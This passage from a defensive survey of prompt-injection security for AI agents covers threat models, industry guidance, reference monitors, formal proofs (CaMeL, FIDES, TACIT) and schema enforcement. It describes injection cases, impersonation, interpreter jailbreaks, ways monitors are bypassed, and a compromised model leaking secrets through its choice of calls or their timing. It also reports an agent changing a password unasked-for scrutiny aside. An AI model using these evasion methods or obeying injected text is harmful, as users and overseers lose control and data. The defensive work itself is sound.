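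The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between parts of an agent. The model and the software that manages its prompts and plans can fail in ways that are hard to predict, while the environment where tools run suits conventional controls with fixed rules, such as limits on file and network access. The same injection may do little in a tightly confined agent but leak data from one with broad file access and stored passwords. The Forum also recommends classifiers that detect attacks, because fixed rules alone may not give an acceptable balance between security and usefulness.

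This disagreement is more about priorities than facts. A designer can use a classifier to reduce the number of attacks that reach the monitor and still leave the classifier out when calculating the largest possible loss.

### Whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection

The guides disagree on how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection, and some are inconsistent. Willison objected in a short post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the earlier NIST edition misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues partly meet this objection by placing both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under direct prompting attacks, but the index still uses "Prompt Injection" as the name for the whole group. They also list jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection, although their glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the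 main user.

Mozilla's 0DIN programme has to work with two incompatible schemes, since ATLAS has a separate entry for jailbreaks and OWASP's 2025 list puts them under prompt injection. 0DIN cites both entries for the same guardrail jailbreak. According to TechFeed's summary, OWASP's 2026 list also puts jailbreaks under prompt injection. *Input threats*, a chapter of OWASP's separate AI Exchange guide, suggests another possible grouping. It distinguishes prompt injection from evasion, which means getting past a decision that a model makes, and mentions jailbreaks alongside evasion when it discusses limits on repeated queries.

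Both classifications are reasonable. Someone who studies how text influences a model may group jailbreaks and prompt injection together, because the same techniques work in both. For example, a false role or an unusual encoding can help a user obtain forbidden instructions or help a stranger take over an agent through a web page. An application designer has more reason to separate them, because the attacker is in a different position in each case and some defenses work against only one.

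Banning the attacker is one such remedy. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that a provider could act against users whose intentions appear malicious. This makes sense when the user typed the attack. But in an indirect injection at the shop, the harmful request comes from the account of the employee who opened the ticket, so a ban would punish that employee, who is the victim.

Rate limits have the same problem. The AI Exchange recommends limiting how often each user, session or access key can query the model. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions would take about a week at one per minute, which leaves time for detection. But a stranger who files tickets never queries the model directly, so the shop would also have to limit tickets per sender. That limit would be weak if a sender could easily create new addresses.

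A designer therefore can't rely on the label alone. If a supplier claims that a filter stops 99% of "prompt injections", the tests may have covered users asking for forbidden content, outsiders hiding commands in documents, or both. The Frontier Model Forum describes classifiers that developers train on both injections and jailbreak attempts. The shop can learn more by asking who wrote the test messages, where they entered the system and what counted as a success.

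0DIN's list also uses "jailbreak" in another sense. An "interpreter jailbreak" escapes the environment that should contain a model by exploiting the model's ability to run code or call tools. In the programme's example, a user persuades a programming assistant to run code that attacks other companies' systems. The attack works because the model writes the code and the container lets that code reach outside systems. A designer would have to treat it as a constraint bypass and fix the container's network rules, regardless of what the model has been trained to refuse.

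### What each model misses

Suppose a customer courteously asks for a refund after the shop's deadline, asks the agent to skip the date check, and the agent complies. A filter for dangerous or offensive content finds none, because a refund is an ordinary request and the reply is polite. A jailbreak threat model does not cover this loss, since the model has produced nothing that its developer trained it to refuse. A reference monitor that compares the order date with the deadline would stop the payment.

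A threat model for indirect injection has a different gap, because it usually treats the user's request as the standard for what the agent should do. In 0DIN's example, a user of a support chatbot with access to billing records pretends to be an authorised administrator and obtains another customer's transaction history. Markers around retrieved documents would not help, because the attack arrives in the user's own message. The application has to identify the customer from the login and restrict access to that customer's records, whatever the user claims in the chat.

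Capability threat models are weakest where a permitted call contains free text. A monitor can check a reply's recipient, length and links, but would still allow a message that falsely denies the customer's right to a refund or asks for a card number. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that cause a model to give false summaries or hide certain sources. They also cite a demonstration in which researchers had a model persuade its user to reveal personal information.

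The harm can occur without a tool call, so a monitor that checks only tool calls can miss it. 0DIN's *Prompt Injection* gives the example of a website that uses a model to summarise its users' comments. An attacker posts a comment with a hidden instruction, and the summary then displays a sentence the attacker chose.

The shop can narrow this gap by treating publication as a separate operation. It could restrict the agent to approved replies, or have an employee read each reply before it goes out. Approved replies work for routine questions but not for unusual complaints. If the shop wants the agent to write its own replies without review, it must rely on the model's training and on content filters, which are uncertain defences.

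A monitor may also miss a call that the agent should have made but didn't. Vassilev and colleagues include attacks that use injected text to forbid a model from using a particular tool. An attacker could write in a ticket that the order lookup is unavailable, leading the shop's agent to reject valid claims. The agent proposes no forbidden call, so the monitor has nothing to refuse. To catch this, the shop would need a separate rule, such as an alert when the agent closes a ticket without looking up the order.

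Memory can prolong such an attack. If the false statement about the lookup tool is stored in memory, the agent may rely on it when handling later tickets. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on false information long after the original source is gone. A threat model limited to single tickets would not cover this, so writing to memory should count as a capability with its own permissions.

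Neither a capability threat model nor a model of indirect injection covers a criminal who runs the whole system. Someone who owns the agent can rewrite its policy and grant it any tool. Other parties control the remaining safeguards, which are the model's training to refuse, the provider's monitoring of accounts and the defences of the systems under attack. Jailbreak resistance therefore matters against such a criminal, even where it adds little to the security of an honest shop.

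### Bug reports and industry guidance

0DIN's severity ratings depend partly on whether an attack reaches beyond the model. 0DIN rates a guardrail jailbreak as low, explaining that it requires no tools or outside data and that "The model itself is the target." System prompt extraction is also low, and an interpreter jailbreak is medium. Prompt injection ranges from low to high, which makes sense because the same technique could change a harmless summary or expose someone's billing history.

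However, the ratings do not measure the damage to a particular application. 0DIN reserves its top rating, severe, for the disclosure of a model's weights and internal structure, largely because of the loss of intellectual property. Stolen weights would matter less to the shop, which uses another company's model, than a way to get unlimited refunds. A low rating for jailbreaks in general also does not measure the risk of a specific case in which the restricted output could help someone cause serious harm.

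OpenClaw applies a stricter test to bug reports about its agent, treating prompt injection as out of scope unless the attack also bypasses a security boundary. VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools* lists the boundaries: trust in the host computer, authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and approval of commands. Under the policy, operators should also not trust the model, and should assume that injected content can manipulate it. An earlier version of the policy, from OpenClaw release 2026.2.22, listed prompt injection attacks as out of scope without mentioning boundaries.

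If instructions in an email lead the agent to run a command that the approval system should have blocked, the vulnerability is reportable because a boundary failed. If they instead lead the agent to forward a private file using a mail tool that its owner has enabled for any recipient, the rule excludes the report because no boundary failed, even though the owner's file has leaked.

The rule is defensible as a way to organise repairs, because maintainers can correct a faulty approval check but have no comparable fix for a model's tendency to follow injected text. But it leaves much of the security work to the operator, who must choose safe permissions. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk from manipulated tool arguments as high, because the protection relies on the user's judgement when approving commands. It gives the same rating to disguised commands that get past the approval list. The project's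 total of accepted vulnerability reports excludes successful injections that did not bypass a boundary.

Guidance from the cloud provider AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also puts the decisive check outside the model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (September 2026) quotes the guidance: "The model is never the control." The guidance describes default-deny at the point of tool invocation, where the system refuses every call that no rule expressly permits, as the most critical design pattern for agents. It recommends a policy engine that evaluates each call according to what it touches and what could go wrong, and human approval for any high-impact action, however confident the system is.

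The same guidance says that an agent should retrieve only records that its user could obtain through the ordinary application. The system should apply this limit before the records reach the model. At the shop, this would protect customers' data from a hostile person in the public chat window, because that person's account can open only their own orders. It would do less against a malicious ticket, because the employee who asks the agent to process it may be allowed to see every order. In that case, the shop still needs a separate check that the order belongs to the ticket's sender.

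The guidance has commercial interests behind it. *Agentic security*, AWS's own summary, promotes the company's detection products, and the SANS Institute marks the accompanying session as sponsored by AWS. The argument for default-deny does not depend on those products, though. Help Net Security points out that the guidance calls for at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before anyone tunes the detection rules, while the riskiest agents are already running. A rule that refuses unlisted calls can work from the first day if the list is right.

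### Stated assumptions and tested ones

Published guidance shows what its authors fear and which parts of a system they trust, but not how often attacks succeed. For example, TechFeed reports that OWASP's 2026 ranking gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and incident data, drawn from 7,714 incidents, about 25%. Prompt injection came first even though, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Attackers may rarely succeed, or victims may not notice or report attacks, and the ranking doesn't show which.

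Even when a threat model includes measurements, they can be hard to compare. OpenClaw's entry for direct injection cites a crowdsourced contest in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. The contest scored attacks on whether the agent both carried them out and concealed them. The same entry gives adaptive attackers a success rate of over 80% against state-of-the-art defences. These figures don't contradict each other, because they describe different attackers and tests. Vassilev and colleagues warn that results in this field are routinely incomparable for that reason, and that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack.

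Controls outside the model also need evidence that they work. The Frontier Model Forum says that the permission controls in standards for connecting agents to tools ultimately depend on "implementation discipline". The shop may have a written limit of £50 on refunds, but the limit holds only if the monitor and the payment service interpret the amount the same way.

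## What can be proved about checks made outside the model

A proof about a check made outside the model establishes only a stated property under stated assumptions, although some supporters of these checks claim that they make an agent provably secure. Supporters also often call the checks "deterministic", but that word can refer to the model, the check or the tool.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

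A model is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, a check if it always gives the same verdict for the same call in the same state, and a tool if the same call always has the same effect. The shop's refund tool may not be deterministic, since the same call could pay the customer once, fail because the payment service is down, or pay twice if the application retries after a lost reply.

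A model's output can vary even at a temperature of zero, a setting developers sometimes use to try to make it deterministic. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token from the model's list of probabilities, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. But computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change those probabilities slightly. For example, in standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a program that adds in the same order rounds the same way every time. The order changes because a server processes many customers' requests in batches and may split up the sums differently when the batch size changes. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one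 the software picks, and all later tokens depend on that choice.

The variation is usually small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with a fixed random seed, divergences were rare and concentrated at a few token positions. The size of the variation also depends on the number format. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the probability of the top-ranked token varied several times more with BF16 than with FP16, both 16-bit formats. Engineers can remove the effect of batch size with specially written code, which, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving software has begun to adopt.

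Repeatable output makes an agent easier to debug, but it doesn't make the agent secure. If a model always responds to the same ticket in the same way, a malicious ticket that works once will work every time. Its response to one ticket also doesn't show how it would respond if the attacker changed a word.

The security argument needs a check that never allows an unauthorised call. If the check is a fixed rule, the designer can verify this in advance. Determinism alone isn't enough, because a check can consistently repeat a wrong verdict. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that asks a language model about any request its prepared rules don't cover and reuses the verdict for the rest of the run. The monitor then repeats any mistake in that verdict, and the model can extend an approval from one file to the whole folder above it.

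The same tool call can have different effects each time, provided the shop has authorised every effect it might have. A refund that pays twice after a retry breaks this condition, so the payment service should detect and ignore repeated requests.

### The monitor argument

Let s be the record that the monitor keeps, such as the amount already refunded on each order. Let c be a proposed call and M(s, c) the monitor's verdict. Let A(s, c) mean that the shop has authorised call c in state s. The argument has two premises:

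1. If c runs in state s, then M(s, c) = allow.
2. If M(s, c) = allow, then A(s, c).

It follows that if c runs in state s, then A(s, c) holds, so no unauthorised call runs. Neither premise refers to the model, so the conclusion holds whatever function the model computes, even one that an attacker has chosen.

The argument extends to a whole session if the monitor updates its record after each call, so that s<sub>i+1</sub> = u(s<sub>i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>), where u is the update rule. It then applies at every step, so the shop had authorised every call at the moment it ran. How useful this guarantee is depends on A. If A only caps single refunds at £50, even the ten refunds that cost the shop £500 were all authorised. If A also caps the total per order at £50, the monitor has to refuse the second refund.

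Premise 1 depends on two of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor: complete mediation (every call goes through it) and tamper resistance. Premise 2 requires that the policy permit nothing beyond the shop's real authority and that untrusted data can't set the policy state.

### How the premises can fail

Complete mediation fails if an effect can occur without passing through the check. *Kairos* (2026) observes that a monitor placed where the agent dispatches its tools can check only the actions the agent declares. If the agent runs a script, this monitor detects the command that starts it but not the network connection the script then opens. Kairos therefore puts its monitor at the layer where the agent's whole environment exchanges data with the outside.

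A related problem is that a command's text may not reveal its effect. *Tether* (2026) points out that earlier monitors assume structured calls that name their targets, whereas a terminal command may not name them. Tether traces the requests that a command makes to the operating system and translates them into a few abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload, which it can check against its policy.

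Calls that run in parallel can also break premise 1. If two £50 refunds reach the monitor together and it checks both before recording either, it will allow both. Dongol's proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) require the monitor to decide one request at a time.

Tamper resistance fails if, for example, a programming agent can edit the file that holds its own permissions. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor called ARM that runs in a separate process from the model, so the agent cannot change ARM's rules. ARM is also the only link between the model's software and the tool server. Both properties depend on how ARM is deployed, not just on its code. If an administrator later added a second connection to the server, tool calls could bypass ARM and the security argument would no longer hold.

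The policy is the hardest part to get right. Kairos explains that whether an effect is authorised often depends on where data came from, which a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or refuse must therefore either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised model under incomplete policies. Average harm on a ten-point scale was 0.69 with every rule in place, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 3.21 when the chance was 40%.

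Mechanical proof can show that a monitor's code has certain properties, but not that its rules are well chosen. *Agenra* (2026) presents a monitor whose core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The proofs cover the same functions that run in production. The design still assumes, without proof, that the surrounding Python code, the declarations of where data comes from, the tools and the human reviewers are reliable. The monitor verifies that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before, but not that the reviewer judged correctly.

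Untrusted data can corrupt the policy state even when the rules are sound. If the shop caps a refund at the price of the order, but the monitor takes that price from the ticket, an attacker can set the limit. To prevent this, Agenra checks the rules against the authenticated request and installs them in a form that tool responses can't rewrite. The danger is easy to overlook in sources that seem internal. Dongol points out that a calendar isn't a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it.

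### Information-flow labels

A rule that checks each call separately can miss a leak that results from two permitted calls together. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to contact a language model in the cloud. A sandbox, which restricts a program to certain files and connections, permits both actions, so the agent can leak the file's contents by sending them to the model.

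Information-flow control attaches labels to data. In the simplest version, each item is labeled trusted or untrusted for integrity, and public or secret for confidentiality. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and secret if any of its inputs is secret.

| Data at the shop | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Public |
| The text of the ticket | Untrusted | Public |
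| The order record | Trusted | Secret |
| A text based on the ticket and the order record | Untrusted | Secret |

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write the combination with the symbol ⊔, called a join, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The last row is (U, L) ⊔ (T, H) = (U, H), where U means untrusted, T trusted, L public and H secret. A model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in the model's context, because nobody can say precisely which parts influenced the output.

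The monitor can then apply two rules. A consequential call, such as a refund, may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. The confidentiality rule alone limits what an injection can disclose, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, because an attacker could still trigger a refund.

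Two levels are too coarse for the shop, because an email to a customer about their own order contains secret data and the monitor would refuse it. Costa and colleagues also use a label that lists the permitted readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. An order record that lists the customer and the staff as readers can then go to that customer but to no other customer.

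A worse problem is that labels spread. Once the agent has read a ticket, its whole context is labelled untrusted, so the monitor would refuse every refund the agent proposes, including legitimate ones. CaMeL and FIDES, described next, keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the calls.

### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads anything

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. Suppose the employee writes, "Look up the order in the newest ticket and refund it if the parcel was late." A CaMeL-style agent would proceed as follows.

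1. A planning model, which sees only this request, writes a short program: read the ticket, extract the order number, look up the order, and refund it if the delivery date is past the promised date.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program step by step, reads the ticket.
3. A second model with no tools extracts the order number from the text.
4. The interpreter records that this number came from the ticket, and carries the record over to any value computed from it.
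5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the origins of the arguments against a policy.

An instruction in the ticket can't add a step, because the program was complete before the agent read the ticket. But the attacker can still influence the values the program uses. If the ticket gives another customer's order number, the second model will extract it, so the policy must check that the order belongs to the ticket's sender.

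Aljumaily and colleagues call CaMeL's security provable. CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't change the program and that every call satisfies the policy, given the recorded origins. This guarantee assumes the planning model has understood the request, the interpreter tracks origins correctly and the policy is right.

Odersky and colleagues, who offer a competing design, object that CaMeL restricts programs to a subset of Python in which the agent can't define its own functions. They also object that CaMeL loses its record of a value's origin once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, which could happen when a user asks a follow-up question about an earlier answer.

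Some tasks don't allow a fixed plan. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The necessary calls depend on what the list contains, so somebody or something has to read it before choosing the calls.

### A machine-checked proof for fixed plans

Dongol proves a result about agents that, like CaMeL, fix a plan first. He begins by asking what counts as a leak. The classical standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depend on secrets. An assistant that tells people when its user is free fails this standard by design.

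Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if any two secrets an attacker can tell apart through an injection can also be told apart through some input to the reference agent. Suppose the assistant may send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar isn't a leak by this standard, because a genuine request would have obtained it too, but one that obtains a password-reset code is, because the reference agent never sends one.

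His main theorem concerns a fence, a rule that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. If the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and the monitor never gives them back, then every plan is relatively secure. The timing matters because if the agent reads an email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret.

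The theorem has several conditions:

- each injection is a single call;
- the model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses;
- the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing;
- the run is finite (a further condition extends the result to infinite runs).

The deployment must also meet seven assumptions, including complete mediation, refusals that the attacker can't see, and sessions that erase what the model has read. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step, so an error in the reasoning is unlikely, and the remaining risk is that a deployment doesn't meet the assumptions.

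A fence would not suit the refund agent, which has to pay and reply after it reads the ticket. Relative security doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, because the reference agent loses the same tools. By this definition, a monitor that refuses every call is trivially secure. The theory also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, as in the basic loop that most developers use, because these agents have no fixed plan to compare against.

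Dongol's definition can accept an injection that makes a secret much easier to obtain. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guessed code is correct, and an injection makes the real agent send the code itself. The definition accepts this because the attacker could already have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them, even though the attacker now needs only one injection instead of thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version of the property.

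*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) applies the same comparison to integrity, which concerns what an attacker can change rather than learn. Most of the insecure agents it examines fail because the monitor allows an injected call that the reference agent can't make. For a designer, this again raises premise 2 and the question of whether the policy is too wide.

### FIDES: labels inside the agent's loop

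FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each tool call as it goes. Its planner, which manages the model's conversation, hides untrusted data from the model. For the same ticket, the steps could be as follows.

1. The ticket reader returns several fields. The customer number comes from the login, so it is trusted, while the free text is untrusted.
2. The planner stores the free text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The conversation therefore stays trusted.
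3. The model asks an isolated second model, which has no tools, whether the ticket reports a late parcel. Software restricts the answer to true or false.
4. The planner reveals the answer. Its label records that it is untrusted but can only be true or false.
5. The model looks up the customer's order and proposes a refund. A policy engine compares the labels of the call and its arguments with the rules before anything runs.

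The strict rule would refuse this refund, because an untrusted answer influenced it. A policy can make an exception for true-or-false answers, since one word can't contain an instruction to email a stranger. If the model instead read the whole ticket, the exception wouldn't apply. Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of their evaluation because most of the test tasks didn't need them.

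The formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. Let d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> be two versions of the stored data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets. Let g be the combined effect on the data of the calls the agent makes when it starts from d<sub>1</sub>. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d<sub>1</sub>) and g(d<sub>2</sub>) also agree on everything public. In other words, changing the secrets while keeping the agent's calls the same would not change the resulting public data.

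The condition that the agent makes the same calls creates a large exception. If the agent sends one approved reply when an account is overdrawn and another when it isn't, the reply reveals the state of the account, but explicit secrecy still holds. The definition also ignores timing and the length of network messages. Costa and colleagues chose it because noninterference would essentially forbid any public action after the agent has read a secret.

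The definition treats the model as a deterministic function, but the labels and rules don't depend on which function it is. One can treat each possible outcome of the model's random choices as a separate function, and the monitor checks the calls in every case, so the definition doesn't bring back the problem of temperature zero.

The guarantee depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although the sender may have shared it more widely. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in their test suite used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it has to decide for every field who could have written it.

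### TACIT: a language that tracks permissions

Odersky and colleagues check the agent's code before it runs. In their system, TACIT, the model writes short Scala programs instead of individual tool calls. Access to a file or a network is an object capability, the kind of unforgeable reference that Hardy proposed for the compiler at Tymshare. TACIT adds to this idea by listing the object capabilities that each piece of code can use in the code's type. A function that turns text into a number and uses no capabilities has the type `String -> Int`. A function that writes text to a file f has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, so its access to the file is visible before it runs.

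Suppose the agent has to summarise a secret contract.

1. The library returns the contract inside a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent can't open.
2. The agent may apply a function to the contents, but only one whose type lists no object capabilities. The compiler rejects a program that tries to pass in a function that writes to a file or contacts a server.
3. For the summary, the agent sends the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model. The result comes back in a wrapper too.
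4. When the program prints the summary, the user sees the text, while the agent sees only a row of asterisks.

Three properties support the guarantee. With capability safety, code can't forge an object capability or use one undetected. With capability completeness, object capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, except those that the software confines at runtime. With local purity, a type can mark a piece of code as free of side effects. To secure these properties, the compiler accepts only a restricted "safe mode" of Scala. This mode excludes features such as unchecked type conversions, which could make a harmful function look harmless.

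The evidence for these properties is incomplete. The underlying type system has machine-checked proofs of soundness, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode needs a further proof. Some library code also bypasses the restrictions, and its programmers must verify it themselves.

TACIT is better at protecting secrets than at limiting refunds. If the shop gives the agent a refund function, the types show that a program can issue refunds, but they don't limit the number of refunds or the total amount. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding such limits as checks inside the library, but leave this to future work. The shop would therefore still need a monitor to enforce these limits.

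The three designs trust different components and leave out different attacks.

| | CaMeL | FIDES | TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's request, the planning model, the interpreter, the policy | The user's request, the tool descriptions, the labels, the policy engine | The compiler, the library, the software that runs the code, the separate model for secrets |
| May be hostile | Text that tools return | Data that tools fetch from untrusted sources | Text that tools return, the user's prompt and the agent's own model |
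| Not covered | False values that the policy accepts | The choice and order of calls, timing | Wrong results, timing, the actions of outside programs that the agent may start |

CaMeL and FIDES take the user's request as the standard, so a hostile customer in a public chat window is outside their threat models. TACIT would still protect wrapped data from that customer, as long as the software shows the unwrapped text only to people who are allowed to read it.

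### Harm within the rules

None of these proofs rules out misuse that the policy allows. Costa and colleagues note that an email could contain instructions to produce an empty summary. The isolated model follows them, the planner sends the empty summary to the right person, and every label is correct. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments, but the agent could then no longer summarise outsiders' emails.

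A policy can permit harmful actions even when there is no attacker. In one test, a user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. The policy allowed the change because the agent had looked only at trusted fields. If the agent had read the untrusted description first, it would have made a better-informed decision, but the policy would have blocked the change.

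Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more checks on arguments can't remove this kind of harm. Besides the false reports, their strictest monitor let through a phishing link in a permitted email during simulation. It blocked nearly everything else, but partly because they judged the attacks by the same policy it enforced. That made Premise 2 true by construction, and a company that writes its own policy can't assume the premise holds.

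### What the choice of call can reveal

A compromised model can also leak a secret through calls that contain no secret data. Suppose the shop allows eight fixed replies, and the attacker and the model share a code that assigns a number to each. By choosing a reply, the model sends one of eight numbers, which is 3 bits (2<sup>3</sup> = 8). In general, a choice among n calls reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> n bits, since an observation with n possible outcomes can't carry more. Over k choices, the limit is k × log<sub>2</sub> n.

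The limit applies to each choice, so an attacker can learn more by filing more tickets. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. Five replies are the fewest that can identify it, because four have only 8<sup>4</sup> (4,096) possible combinations and five have 8<sup>5</sup> (32,768). A shop that wants to protect such a code should keep it out of the context of the model that chooses the reply.

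The number n has to count every outcome the attacker can distinguish, including calls with different arguments and no call at all. If the agent can set a refund to any whole number of pence up to £50, the amount alone has 5,000 possible values and can carry about 12.3 bits. Free text can carry far more, so the limit is useful only for short lists of options.

Timing and refusals can also leak information. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tells the agent to send a secret instead. The monitor allows the injected call only if the secret equals the approved reply. The attacker receives the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two are equal, so an attacker who can measure the delay learns whether they match. Visible refusals can reveal similar facts. Hiding them from outsiders helps, but the agent must still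 learn of a refusal, as Kairos notes, or it will continue as if the action had taken place. A compromised model can then reveal the refusal through its next permitted call.

The same calculation bounds how much an attacker can influence the agent. When FIDES restricts an answer about a ticket to true or false, the ticket's author controls at most 1 bit of what the planner receives. One bit is too little to carry an instruction but enough to determine whether the shop pays a refund. The shop should therefore use the answer only to select tickets for closer review, and base the refund on the delivery date in the order record.

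## What a schema guarantees, and where boundary-case inputs get past it

Most tools already have one check outside the model, the schema for their calls. At the shop, the schema for a refund might require a four-digit order number and an amount between £0.01 and £500.00. A designer needs to know how reliably software enforces such a schema and how much harm a call that satisfies it can still do.

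### Two ways to enforce a schema

With validation after generation, the application parses the call the model has written and checks it against the schema. If the call doesn't match, the application rejects it or asks the model to try again. This works with any model because it needs only the finished text.

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing. Before each token, the software that runs the model works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula, which with simplified letters reads

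q(v) = p(v) / Z if token v is in the valid set V, and q(v) = 0 otherwise

where p(v) is the model's own probability for v and Z is the sum of p over all the tokens in V. Suppose the model has just written the name of the amount field. It gives 60% to a quotation mark, 30% to the digit 4 and 10% to the digit 5. The schema requires a number, so the quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text, drops to zero. Z is then 0.4, and the two digits end up with 75% and 25%.

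*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that the method is sound. The software permits a token only if the resulting text can still be completed to fit the grammar, and it permits the end-of-text token only once the text is valid. Any output that ends with that token therefore fits the grammar. The proof assumes that the software computes the set of permitted tokens correctly, and it doesn't cover output that stops early.

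Constrained decoding can make weak models much more likely to follow a schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models whose output fitted the schema between 78.6% and 92.9% of the time without it. Constrained decoding raised all five to 100%. It fixed mistakes such as a price written as text instead of a number, but not failures to understand the instruction.

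Constrained decoding can produce a call that the model would rarely have finished by itself. In an example by Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". Their model starts with "b" 40% of the time, but then continues with "a" only 1% of the time. If the model wrote freely and the software kept only the valid outputs, "ba" would make up about 0.7% of them. Under constrained decoding it makes up 40%, because "a" is the only continuation allowed after "b".

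OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it always tries to fit the schema. An agent that starts a refund call by mistake may likewise have to finish it. The guide suggests telling the model what to return when the input is unrelated, such as empty parameters. The shop could add a "no refund" option to the call for the same reason.

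Constrained decoding usually runs on the provider's servers, so the shop receives only the result. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says developers don't need to validate and retry calls. But an application that skips validation adds the provider's decoder to its trusted base. Validating the call again takes little code and keeps the security argument from depending on the decoder.

### Exceptions to the guarantee

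Both companies list cases in which the output may not match the schema. They also list unsupported features of JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses for safety reasons | The refusal takes precedence over the schema | A separate field reports the refusal |
| The output reaches its length limit | The call may be incomplete | The call may be incomplete |
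| The schema sets a minimum or maximum number | Not supported | Supported, except on fine-tuned models |
| The schema limits the number of items in a list | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 | Minimum and maximum, except on fine-tuned models |
| The schema uses an unsupported feature | The request returns an error | The request returns an error |

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) points out that ordinary constrained decoding permits a token if a valid ending of any length exists, without checking whether that ending fits in the remaining tokens. As a result, the output can be cut off before it reaches a valid ending.

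The missing support for maximum values matters most for refunds. A developer who sends Anthropic a raw schema with a maximum of 500 gets a visible error. But according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of the company's programming helpers move the maximum into the field's description, which the model may not follow. Some helpers also validate the response against the original schema, and only those enforce the limit, so the shop should check the amount in its own code.

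There are partial workarounds. Anthropic's flight-booking example limits the number of passengers by listing the integers from 1 to 10 as the permitted values, but listing 50,000 amounts would be impractical. The shop could instead have the model write the amount as text that matches a pattern, such as up to three digits, a point and two digits. That would cap refunds at £999.99, almost twice the intended limit.

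Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list, and a response with the wrong capitals arrives without an error. Suppose the shop offers "Store credit" and "Bank refund", and its code pays money for anything other than an exact match with "Store credit". If the model writes "Store Credit", the customer gets money instead of credit. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitals when they compare such values. It would also be safer for the code to refuse any value it doesn't recognise.

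Engines for constrained decoding can also enforce a schema incorrectly. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,558 real schemas and compares six engines on most of them. The paper distinguishes three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error, and empirical coverage if its outputs in the experiments fit the schema. It has true coverage only if it permits exactly the texts that the schema permits. Experiments can't establish true coverage, because a schema may permit infinitely many texts.

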